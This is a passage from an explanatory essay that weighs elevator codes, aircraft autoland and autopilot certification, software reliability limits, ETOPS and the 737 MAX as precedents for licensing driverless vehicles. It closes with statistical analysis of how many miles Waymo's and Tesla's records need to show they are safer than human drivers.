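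The committee wrote mostly design rules. Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 3* quotes the rule on passenger cars, which required walls and a roof, with any gaps in the walls too small for a two-inch ball. A car could have at most two entrances, each with a door or gate and an electric contact, and it needed an emergency exit in the roof at least 16 inches wide. The 1925 edition added tests of rated capacity, which are closer to performance standards.

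The 1921 edition already covered operatorless elevators. It applied the same rule to them as to other passenger cars, except that a "button-control" elevator could run with its gate open if no passenger was inside. So the committee treated the elevator without an operator as a known type of machine nearly thirty years before office workers rode one.

A code of this kind becomes law only where a state, province or city adopts it. The local authority then typically issues a permit for each installation, and an inspector tests the elevator in its building before it opens and again at intervals. Gray's *The First Elevator Inspectors' Manual* dates the first national manual for these inspectors to 1937. Carmakers don't face a similar inspection of each vehicle, because certification or type approval covers every copy of a model.

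The main code, now A17.1, has grown with the technology. The 1921 edition had 25 pages, according to ASME's *Heavy Lifting*, and the twenty-fourth, from 2025, has more than 500, according to ANSI's *ASME A17.1-2025*. Detailed rules are awkward for a manufacturer with a new idea, because whoever wrote a rule about ropes may not have considered an elevator without them. The manufacturer can ask the local authority for an exemption, which suits a one-off installation but would be tedious for a product sold in fifty states.

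For such products, ASME and its Canadian counterpart, CSA, published A17.7, the *Performance-based safety code for elevators and escalators*, in 2007. CSA's 2025 edition has replaced the original. According to the handbook to A17.1, the designer must satisfy a list of essential safety requirements, which set goals without prescribing how to meet them, and must carry out a risk assessment to show that the design meets them. An accredited certification organisation examines this process with the designer and supplies the documentation. Alberta, for example, has adopted both codes, according to AEDARSA's *elevating devices regulations*.

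A17.7 is the part of elevator regulation most like the approach that developers of driverless vehicles say they want, because it leaves elevator companies free to choose the design. But the certifier examines the designer's reasoning about what could go wrong, which makes A17.7 similar to a safety case. A company can also use it before any passenger has ridden in the new elevator, which data-only licensing would not allow.

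None of these histories mentions an authority that approved operatorless elevators because accident statistics showed they were safer. The closest thing is the accident reports behind the early local codes, which the drafters used to decide which safeguards to require. A report that someone fell down an open shaft gives a regulator reason to require a gate, but it doesn't show how many people fall per million trips or whether elevators with operators are safer than those without.

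Manufacturers claimed that automatic elevators were safer than human operators. An Otis advertisement of 1926 called push-button transport "Safer and surer than human hands and heads", and Lerch wrote in his patent application that automatic elevators were substantially safer because they did not depend on fallible human judgement. Musk's remark about tired and drunk operators makes a similar argument. But Otis was addressing architects and building owners, and Lerch was addressing the patent office. Neither was asking a safety regulator to drop the rules about doors and brakes.

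### The shaft and the road

An elevator runs on rails in a shaft that the code requires to be kept closed. Icon's *Lifted: A Cultural History of the Elevator* quotes Bernard's description of the shaft as a "hermetically sealed" conduit. It wasn't always sealed. A month after the 1861 accident, the factory owner it had injured reached for the control rope, slipped and fell to his death down the unguarded shaft. Builders made the shaft safe by shutting people out of it, and interlocks now keep the landing doors closed when the car isn't there. A driverless taxi has to share its route with children, cyclists and roadworks, and no city could fence off every street the taxi uses.

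The shaft also limits what can happen. The Franklin Institute committee interviewed Ihlder, inspected a working machine in Philadelphia and tried every combination of events that its members could think of. A ten-storey building with one button per floor in the car and the usual up and down buttons on the landings has 28 buttons, which can be on or off in more than 268 million combinations. The committee's approach was still sensible, because the devices that prevent deaths work independently of the buttons, so nobody has to test every combination. The interlock needs to detect only whether a door is open, and the governor only whether the car is going too fast.

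Driverless vehicles have no equally simple check. Whether it is safe to continue at 30 miles an hour depends on whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian or a plastic bag, and the vehicle has to determine that with much the same kind of software whose errors the check is supposed to guard against. An independent braking system can help, but it also has to recognise what is in front of it. This is the most important difference for approval, because an inspector can test an interlock by opening a door but has no comparable test for pedestrian recognition.

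Nearly every elevator safety device relies on the assumption that a stationary car is safe. This is usually true in a shaft, where passengers can wait for the engineer, but there are exceptions. The 1925 Otis panel had an emergency switch behind glass that let the car run with its doors open in case of fire. On a road, stopping can create a new danger, such as when a vehicle halts in a fast lane, on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine.

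Google borrowed the elevator's stop button for its prototype car. Henn (2015) reported in a companion piece that the car's button was big and red and sat under a Plexiglas shield. Urmson said he had never pressed the one in an elevator but found it comforting to know it was there. The car had a separate button for pulling over, which is harder than stopping and usually what a passenger would need. California's regulators still required Google to add a temporary steering wheel and brake before testing the car on public roads.

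Elevators and driverless vehicles also put different people at risk. A faulty elevator in an enclosed shaft mostly endangers its passengers, who chose to ride and can take the stairs if the building isn't too tall, so those who get used to it are accepting a risk to themselves. A driverless vehicle also endangers pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to the ride and get nothing from it. Passengers who trust the vehicle can't accept that risk for them.

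Operators had also protected passengers from one another, which became obvious only after they left. The 1963 news item describes young women who would not board an empty automatic car and waited for half a dozen other people to get in first. No police figures showed that crime had risen, but some newer buildings had installed television cameras. A count of mechanical accidents would not have captured this problem, nor would a crash rate capture it in driverless taxis.

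Advocates can fairly reply that the elevator was only ever a precedent for public acceptance. Urmson, talking to Nextgov, spoke only of riders' trust and made no claim about regulators. Seidman and Gaon (2020), in *A Future without Human Driving*, likewise cite the "driverless elevator" as a case in which public confidence took time to build. The history supports them. Passengers in 1954 were nervous of driverless elevators that worked, manufacturers reassured them with voices and buttons, and within a generation hardly anyone thought about it. A regulator who refused to approve a safe driverless vehicle merely because people found it strange would repeat the building owners' caution.

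The passengers of the 1950s were getting used to elevators that already had brakes, governors and interlocks, under a safety code that was then thirty years old. Their confidence was justified because other people had already made the elevators safe. They would have come to trust an elevator with a rare, deadly fault in much the same way, at least until the fault killed someone.

An advocate could still argue that the 1921 code used design rules because nobody had a good count of trips and injuries, while a robotaxi company can log every mile. This is a fair point, and the code's growth from 25 pages to more than 500 is a warning about relying on design rules. The elevator industry addressed that problem with A17.7, which lets the designer of a new elevator depart from the detailed rules only after taking an outside certifier through everything that could go wrong.

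## Aircraft autopilots and automatic landing: how they were certified

An ordinary autopilot, the kind to which Musk compared Tesla's driver assistance, holds an aircraft's course and height while the pilot watches. An automatic landing system can land on a runway that the pilots can't see, but they stay at the controls, ready to take over or climb away. People call both of these "autopilot", and they also use the word for flight with nobody aboard who can take over. Only that last kind resembles a driverless vehicle, and no passenger airline uses it.

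### From a gyroscope to an emergency button

On 18 June 1914 Lawrence Sperry flew over a crowd near Paris in a contest for aviation safety devices. He stood up and held both hands in the air while his mechanic, Emile Cachin, walked out on the wing. The aircraft stayed level, and according to *Aircrew and Automation* (1985) the spectators could see the ailerons, the hinged panels on the wings, moving by themselves. HistoryNet reports that Sperry's was the only one of the 57 aircraft in the contest with a gyroscopic stabiliser.

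Time's *Aeronautics Gyroscopic Stabilizer* describes a later version in which two spinning wheels kept their orientation while the aeroplane tilted around them. The tilt closed electrical contacts, and electromagnets then moved the ailerons, rudder and elevator until the aeroplane was level and back on course. The pilot barely touched the controls except at take-off and landing. If the stabiliser failed in the cruise, the pilot could fly by hand.

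When an aircraft is just above the runway, its pilot has much less time to correct a failure. Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit worked on this problem from 1945. *Blind Faith* (Ferrier, 2024) reports that by that November the unit's engineers had linked autopilots to radio altimeters in their test aircraft. A radio beam guided the aircraft down the approach but wasn't accurate enough for the last part. There, the engineers used magnetic cables on the ground to keep the aircraft in line with the runway and the altimeter to judge its height.

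In flight tests, this system landed much more accurately than pilots did by hand in good visibility. Despite this accuracy, the engineers regarded safety and reliability as the outstanding problem for airline use, because a system with a single set of equipment had no backup if something failed. In December 1962, the aviation minister told Parliament that the system had made over 10,000 safe landings (Hansard, 1962). The Royal Air Force was already bringing it into use, but the minister was still discussing a civil version with manufacturers.

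That version went into the Trident, an airliner whose makers had planned for automatic landing from the start, according to *Automatic Landing* (1964). MiGFlug's *Hawker Siddeley Trident* dates the first automatic landing in scheduled service to 10 June 1965 and the first genuinely blind one to 4 November 1966. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had by then certified the Boeing 707 landing system described in *The Boeing/Bendix Automatic Landing System for the 707 Aircraft* (1965).

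Garmin's Autoland comes closer to flight without a pilot. The FAA first certified it in 2020, on the Piper M600, a small propeller aircraft. A passenger presses a button, or the system starts by itself if the pilot stops responding. It selects a suitable runway, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands and stops the engine. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system engaged automatically, and the two pilots, who were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, decided to let it land the aircraft.

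Autoland is for emergencies in which there may be nobody able to fly the aircraft. A system that worked nine times in ten would be a great improvement on having no pilot, but it would be too unreliable for daily use on an airliner. A driverless taxi needs its ADS on every trip, so Autoland is a weak precedent for licensing one.

### One in a billion

Before the FAA or its European counterpart approves an airliner, the manufacturer has to work out how each system could fail and what would happen to the aircraft. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. In simplified form, the scale looks like this:

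| Severity | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | A little more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators call the last probability "extremely improbable". European guidance, which the training company Sassofia (2024) reproduces, defines such a failure as one that nobody expects in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. The FAA's guidance on these assessments, *AC 25.1309-1B*, defines the average probability as the number of times the failure is expected to occur over the life of the whole fleet, divided by the fleet's total flying hours. The manufacturer therefore has to predict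 this figure before the fleet exists.

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from a goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flying hours, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. If a large aircraft has about 100 separate failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flying hours. This limit is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years from just one of its many critical systems.

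Under the European guidance, engineers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however low the probability, and no such failure may be catastrophic. Sassofia (2024) reproduces this passage too. Engineers usually meet this requirement by adding backups and by separating systems, so that one fire or burst pipe can't disable both a system and its backup. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) warns that one of these techniques alone is seldom adequate.

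A backup system offers little protection if it has already failed unnoticed. Until 2024, American rules could allow an airliner in which a hidden fault plus one more failure would cause a crash. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September of that year, requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of such combinations. The agency cited accidents, incidents and service difficulties as its reason. As with the early elevator codes, accident reports led to another design requirement.

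Even in aviation, the industry best known for probability targets, regulators use design rules and performance standards where they don't trust anyone's probabilities. An evacuation depends on so many circumstances that the FAA hasn't been able to define scenarios for emergency exits and lighting, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests. For wheel brakes, it requires that a single failure at most double the stopping distance.

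### What an automatic landing had to show

With human pilots, roughly one landing in a million ended in a fatal accident. Britain's airworthiness authority started from that rate and decided in the early 1960s that automatic landing should cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. In the notation used earlier for data-only licensing, it set k at about 0.1. This is a precedent for judging a machine against a human benchmark.

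But nobody could prove the rate by counting landings. A system with a true accident rate of 3 in 10,000 would still have about a 5% chance of making 10,000 landings without an accident. So 10,000 accident-free landings rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 3,300. To rule out rates above one in ten million, the Experimental Unit would have needed 30 million landings without an accident.

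The engineers therefore treated equipment failures separately, relying on design and arithmetic. The Trident had three control channels working in parallel, and if one disagreed with the other two, they overrode it. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 hours and the dangerous part of a landing lasts 30 seconds. The chance that a given channel fails in those 30 seconds is about 8 in a million. The chance that two of the three fail is about 3 × (8 in a million)², or roughly one in five billion. Engineers can support this estimate without observing a double failure, by measuring how often one channel fails, which a test bench can show within months, and giving good reasons for thinking that the channels fail independently.

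An aircraft can also land badly when nothing is broken, because of gusts or an imperfect radio beam. To study this, engineers make enough real landings to check that a simulator behaves like the aircraft, then simulate very large numbers of landings with random winds, weights and beam errors. Under the FAA's criteria for the worst visibility, no more than one landing in a million may touch down less than 200 feet beyond the start of the runway. The same limit applies to touching down more than 2,700 feet beyond the start, or with a wheel more than 70 feet from the centre line.

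The next step is to count landings in ordinary service. European rules have required an airline that wants to land in the thickest fog to make at least 100 approaches and landings with its own aircraft. By the same reasoning as before, 100 perfect landings rule out only failure rates above about 3%. The landings can still expose problems the analysis missed, such as poor maintenance or a runway with an irregular guidance beam.

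Approval also depends on people outside the system. In fog, airports keep other traffic away from the radio beam, which protects the aircraft somewhat as a closed shaft protects an elevator. An airline pilot with more than 18,000 hours, writing in The Local Voice, describes how crews discuss what they will do if the automatic landing goes wrong, memorise the failures and practise taking over. The pilot wrote that in aviation "you don't get to grade your own emergency drills", and admired Tesla's crash figures but objected that they used Tesla's own definitions and data.

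### Why flying hours can't prove it

One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 270 years. A fleet that exactly met the target would have, on average, one failure in that time. Showing with confidence that the true rate was below the target would take several times longer.

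Two papers from 1993 explain why software makes this especially awkward. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, wrote from NASA's Langley Research Center. They began with black-box testing, in which the tester runs the system, counts failures and ignores what is inside. This is the engineering equivalent of licensing on the safety record. For a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, they calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for a single failure:

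| Copies on test | Expected wait |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fixing bugs found in testing makes software more reliable, but reaching the required reliability this way can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli estimated the time using data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell steeply as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug would cause failures more rarely than the one before, so finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years of testing.

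They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, which would then vote like the Trident's channels. Voting protects against hardware that wears out, but separate teams can make the same programming mistakes, particularly on the hardest inputs. Showing that the versions fail independently at such low rates would require the same impossibly long test.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period with no failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the software, they derived a simple formula:

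chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of hours already completed without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of completing another 1,000 is a half, and the chance of completing another 9,000 is a tenth. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion such hours. Someone who already has strong reasons to trust the software needs fewer hours of testing, but then most of their confidence comes from those reasons, not from the test.

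Littlewood and Strigini add two warnings that matter for cars. First, a reliability estimate holds only for the environment in which the software ran, and nobody knew how to convert it into an estimate for a different one. Second, a bad fix can make the software worse by any amount, so a long record before an update doesn't prove much about the updated version without other evidence that the update introduced no new fault.

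The difficulty in both papers comes from how demanding the target is. Counting failures could readily verify a target of one failure in 10,000 hours. Computing has also become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in their review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that developers could now simulate very long tests. It remains uncertain whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the results can detect a wrong answer.

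### A prescribed way of writing software

Regulators can't measure the failure rate of flight software before approving it, so they look at how the manufacturer wrote it. The usual standard is DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, which has five levels based on how bad a failure would be. At the top level, where a failure could be catastrophic, the manufacturer must meet 71 objectives. These include written requirements, tests for every requirement, and a link from each piece of code back to the requirement it serves. Someone other than the programmer has to check much of this work.

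The tests must also exercise the code thoroughly. For example, if a warning sounds when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, testers must show that changing the height alone can switch the warning on or off, and that changing the wheel position alone can too. This catches conditions that have no effect because of a programming error. Such testing is very expensive, and researchers have had trouble showing how much safety it adds.

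The standard doesn't convert any of this into a failure rate. It gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because, according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods didn't produce results that deserved confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered this evasive. As they saw it, the authorities demanded a very low failure probability and, since nobody could prove it, accepted an insufficient method instead. They found little hard evidence that the recommended practices work, and complained that the industry had collected hardly any. Other engineers disagreed, concluding from the same arithmetic that it is right to check the process if nobody can measure the failure rate.

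Critics of DO-178C argue that it provides too little evidence about the finished system. An advocate of data-only licensing could fairly cite this criticism, since a safety record looks good if the alternative is documents whose value nobody has measured. But the critics wanted more kinds of evidence, with an honest statement of how much confidence each one supports.

Driverless vehicles would have trouble meeting DO-178C, because a neural network that has learned to recognise pedestrians has no line of code that engineers can trace to a requirement about pedestrians. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler advised engineers to limit the number of interacting components and keep their failures simple, so that engineers can analyse them. Aviation regulators now face the same problem. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September 2026 the European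 Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was moving towards specific requirements for AI in cockpits and elsewhere.

### Engine shutdowns and longer routes

Aviation's best precedent for licensing on data is ETOPS (extended twin-engine operations), a programme that concerns engine reliability rather than autopilots. From 1953 American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour of an airport in case an engine failed, so most ocean routes required aircraft with three or four engines. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines the rule was written for. In 1985 the FAA began to let twin-engine airliners fly up to two hours from an airport, and in 1988 up to three.

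To be approved, an aircraft and engine combination usually first needed about 250,000 engine hours of service worldwide. The regulator then looked at how often engines had shut down in flight. The limit was 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for two-hour routes, 0.02 for three-hour routes and, later, 0.01 for longer ones. Here a measured record does open routes that were closed before, and an airline whose engines start shutting down more often must investigate and correct the problem.

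Counting works because regulators chose something that happens often enough to count. At 0.02 per 1,000 hours, 250,000 hours should produce about five shutdowns. What everyone actually fears is losing both engines, and for that they need a calculation:

chance per flight hour of losing both ≈ 2λ × λT

λ is the hourly shutdown rate of one engine, and T is the length of the diversion in hours. Either engine can fail first, which gives 2λ, and the other must then fail before the aircraft lands, which gives λT. With λ at 0.00002 and a three-hour diversion, the product of the two terms is about 2.4 in a billion.

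This is only true if the engines fail independently. In 1983 mechanics servicing an Eastern Air Lines TriStar left the oil seals off all three engines. The engines lost their oil on the way from Miami to Nassau, and the crew got back to Miami only because they were able to restart one. No one could have predicted this from a shutdown rate. ETOPS rules therefore restrict the same mechanic from doing the same job on both engines during one visit. They also set design requirements, such as enough backup electrical power and cargo fire suppression that lasts for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes.

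Authorities also disagreed under ETOPS about whether a service record is necessary. In 1995 the FAA allowed Boeing's new 777 to fly three-hour routes from its first day in service, based on its design and a test programme that included 1,000 flights by one aircraft. European authorities allowed only two hours at first and wanted experience in service before extending the limit. The Europeans were closer to the data-only view that a maker can't get approval without a record, but neither authority treated a record as enough.

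### The 737 MAX

Safety analysis can also fail badly. Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in May 2017, had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018, false readings from one sensor caused MCAS to push the nose of a Lion Air flight down repeatedly until the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

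Boeing's engineers had rated the effect of a mistaken MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because they assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. They hadn't tested how pilots would react to the confusing set of alarms that a faulty sensor also sets off. If they had rated the effect catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prevented MCAS from relying on one sensor. The software process didn't catch the problem, because MCAS did what its specification required. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own staff.

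So regulators approved a dangerous aircraft after an assessment that looked thorough, and real-world data revealed the mistake. This is a serious argument for monitoring safety records. But the MAX had flown for 17 months without a fatal accident before the first crash, and a regulator who looked only at that record would have had no reason to ground it. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

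The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the nose rises too high. Congress responded by strengthening the assessments. FAA guidance now implements Congress's instruction that manufacturers clearly document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots are expected to react.

### Taking a pilot out

Airliners need at least two pilots, but some manufacturers want regulators to let one rest while the other flies alone during cruise. EASA has studied the idea since 2021, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). In January 2025 the agency postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025).

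The research ended that summer with a negative result. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon, Roelen et al., 2025) assessed the risks for EASA, and the wider project used workshops, surveys and simulator experiments. Although autopilots have flown most of the cruise for a century, EASA concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. The lone pilot might fall ill, become drowsy or need the toilet, and would have nobody to check their work. The resting pilot might be groggy on waking. EASA first wants data and experience from normal flights, with both pilots aboard, to show that new cockpit technology is beneficial.

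For about 40 years the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let specially trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, although the design required two pilots. The agency withdrew these exemptions in September 2026, affecting about 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*, reports that a review had found widespread noncompliance with the training conditions. An automatically generated summary published with that article gives an accident rate twice as high with one pilot as with two.

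FAA head Bryan Bedford acknowledged that the decision had seemed abrupt but said it rested on years of data, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). A month later, the agency was considering restoring the permission through a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an aircraft's design (Daleo, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*, 2026). Although poor data helped end the permission, restoring it may depend on a review of the design.

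Pilots' unions oppose any reduction in the number of pilots on airliners. The International Transport Workers' Federation joined their campaign in December 2026. In its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, one union leader said that "one pilot means no backup". The unions have jobs to protect, as New York's elevator operators did, but EASA, which doesn't, has for now reached a similar conclusion.

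### Whether driving needs a lower standard

One could object that none of this should apply to cars. Airliners are already so safe that a new system must be extraordinarily good to avoid making things worse, whereas human drivers kill people every day. Littlewood and Strigini themselves accepted that a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk where it replaces a failure-prone human activity, and gave robotic surgery as an example. In 2011 they added that setting a less strict target is a legitimate political decision about acceptable risk, and better than pretending to have proved a stricter one.

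The "one in a billion" figure applies to a single failure condition, so it exaggerates the gap between the two standards. The goal for all of an airliner's systems combined is one accident in 10 million hours. Musk's figure for American roads in 2016 was one death per 89 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, this is one death in about 3 million hours, so the airliner goal is about three times stricter per vehicle hour. According to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Autopilot to remain in beta until it is ten times safer*, Musk said that Tesla would stop calling Autopilot "beta" once it reached one death per 890 million miles. At the same speed, that is one death in about 30 million hours, which would be stricter than the airliner goal, although a single airliner accident can kill hundreds of people.

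A large fleet can drive enough miles to measure rates like these, so the 1993 papers don't rule out using driving data to check whether an ADS kills fewer people than human drivers do. This takes a great many miles, but not 114,000 years. The reply succeeds on this point, and a developer doesn't need to prove a rate of one failure in a billion hours to show that its vehicles are an improvement.

Others doubt that the road death rate is the right place to start. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* objects to Musk's habit of telling critics to "do the math". After a plane crash, investigators find out what went wrong and prevent it from happening again, even though flying is safer than driving. The article also argues that people are right to worry more about complex, centralised systems that they have to trust, though it concedes that they worry too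 little about ordinary cars. One practical reason for the extra worry is that a fault in an ADS is in every vehicle that runs the same software, whereas one driver's tiredness doesn't spread to other drivers.

Small private planes crash much more often than airliners, and the FAA set a more lenient standard for their equipment. In its guidance for the smallest single-engine planes, it started from about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, attributed a tenth of these to failed systems, and divided the result among ten possible failure conditions. This gives a limit of one in a million per flight hour for each condition, a thousand times more lenient than the airliner figure. The agency hoped that cheaper approval would get useful safety equipment into more small planes, which is close to the argument for approving driverless vehicles early. It still required manufacturers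 to analyse how the equipment could fail, and didn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic.

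## Waymo's and Tesla's records: how many miles prove what

The number of miles an automated driving system needs to show that it is safer than human drivers depends mainly on whether the regulator counts injuries, which are fairly common, or deaths, which are rare. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. In July, Tesla reported 380,000.

### Miles without a death

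Suppose that an ADS causes r deaths per mile on average. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rn). As with the automatic landings, if that chance is only 5% and the ADS has just driven n miles without a death, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below r. For any confidence level C, the condition is

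e^(−rn) = 1 − C

and solving it for n gives

miles needed = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r

Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, the miles needed at 95% confidence are three divided by the rate.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is below the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the 50% confidence that carmakers sometimes accept for components, 64 million miles would be enough. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars kill people at less than half the human rate would take 550 million miles without a death.

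One death doesn't end the attempt, but it raises the requirement for matching human drivers from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure a rate precisely, or to detect a modest improvement:

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if nothing happens | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
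| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating a rate to within 20% requires about 96 events, or (1.96 ÷ 0.2)². At the human death rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The bottom row assumes that the regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With 5 billion miles, the chance is only 50%. If the ADS is just 5% safer, the regulator needs 215 billion miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

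Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety" before selling their cars. Brad Templeton complained in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, on Brad Ideas, that commentators had exaggerated this into a claim that nobody could ever test a driverless car. He wrote that a car ten times safer than people would need far less testing, though he didn't expect the first ones to be that good.

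The formula behind the 11 billion miles doesn't work for such a car, because it relies on a normal approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only for more than about 30 events. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using this approximation where crashes are few. The approximation has little effect on the 11 billion figure, since a fleet 20% safer than people would have about 99 deaths over that distance. But for a car that is 90% safer, the formula gives 70 million miles, which can't be right, because even a perfect car needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives 435 million miles with at most one death, which a fleet this safe would have about a 92% chance of achieving.

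All these figures are based on the vehicle and the human benchmark staying the same while the miles build up, but both change. Developers improve the software during testing, and the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### What Waymo has measured

Waymo's engineers have repeated their comparison with human drivers as the company's cars have driven more miles. At 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). In 2025 they published a larger study in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles up to that January. InsideEVs reports that 31.1 million of those miles were in Phoenix and 18.2 million in San Francisco. The rest were in Los Angeles and Austin.

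eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results of the larger study: 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians. The serious-injury figure depended on very few crashes. At the human rates Waymo now uses, it would mean about two crashes where people would have had twelve, and a count of two is compatible with any reduction from about 40% to 98%.

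The newest figures on Waymo's safety site run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human figure is exact. They account for chance variation but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

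Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage in the counties where it operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Police nationwide recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Comparing Waymo's crashed cars with the 1.9 figure would make an automated driving system that is exactly as safe as human drivers look much worse.

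The benchmark differs a great deal from city to city:

| City | Waymo's miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |

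Waymo's rate is similar everywhere, but the rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A regulator who required a rate 75% below that of human drivers would therefore pass Waymo in San Francisco and fail it in Phoenix, even though its cars hurt slightly fewer people per mile in Phoenix.

A perfect record can also mean little in cities where Waymo has driven few miles. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious injuries for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 serious-injury crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, and a fleet no safer than they are would have a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over 67 million miles, so Waymo's record of none there is strong evidence that it is safer.

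Waymo's smallest improvement over human drivers is in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. At intersections, it had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 for human drivers.

Insurance claims give a separate measure, because insurers generally pay a liability claim only if their own driver bears some of the blame. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with a human baseline of more than 500,000 claims. In the results Human Progress quotes, Waymo had nine property damage claims where human drivers would have had 78, and two bodily injury claims where they would have had 26. Those are reductions of 88% and 92%. By the same method as before, the intervals are about 78–95% and 72–99%. Both injury claims were still open at the time.

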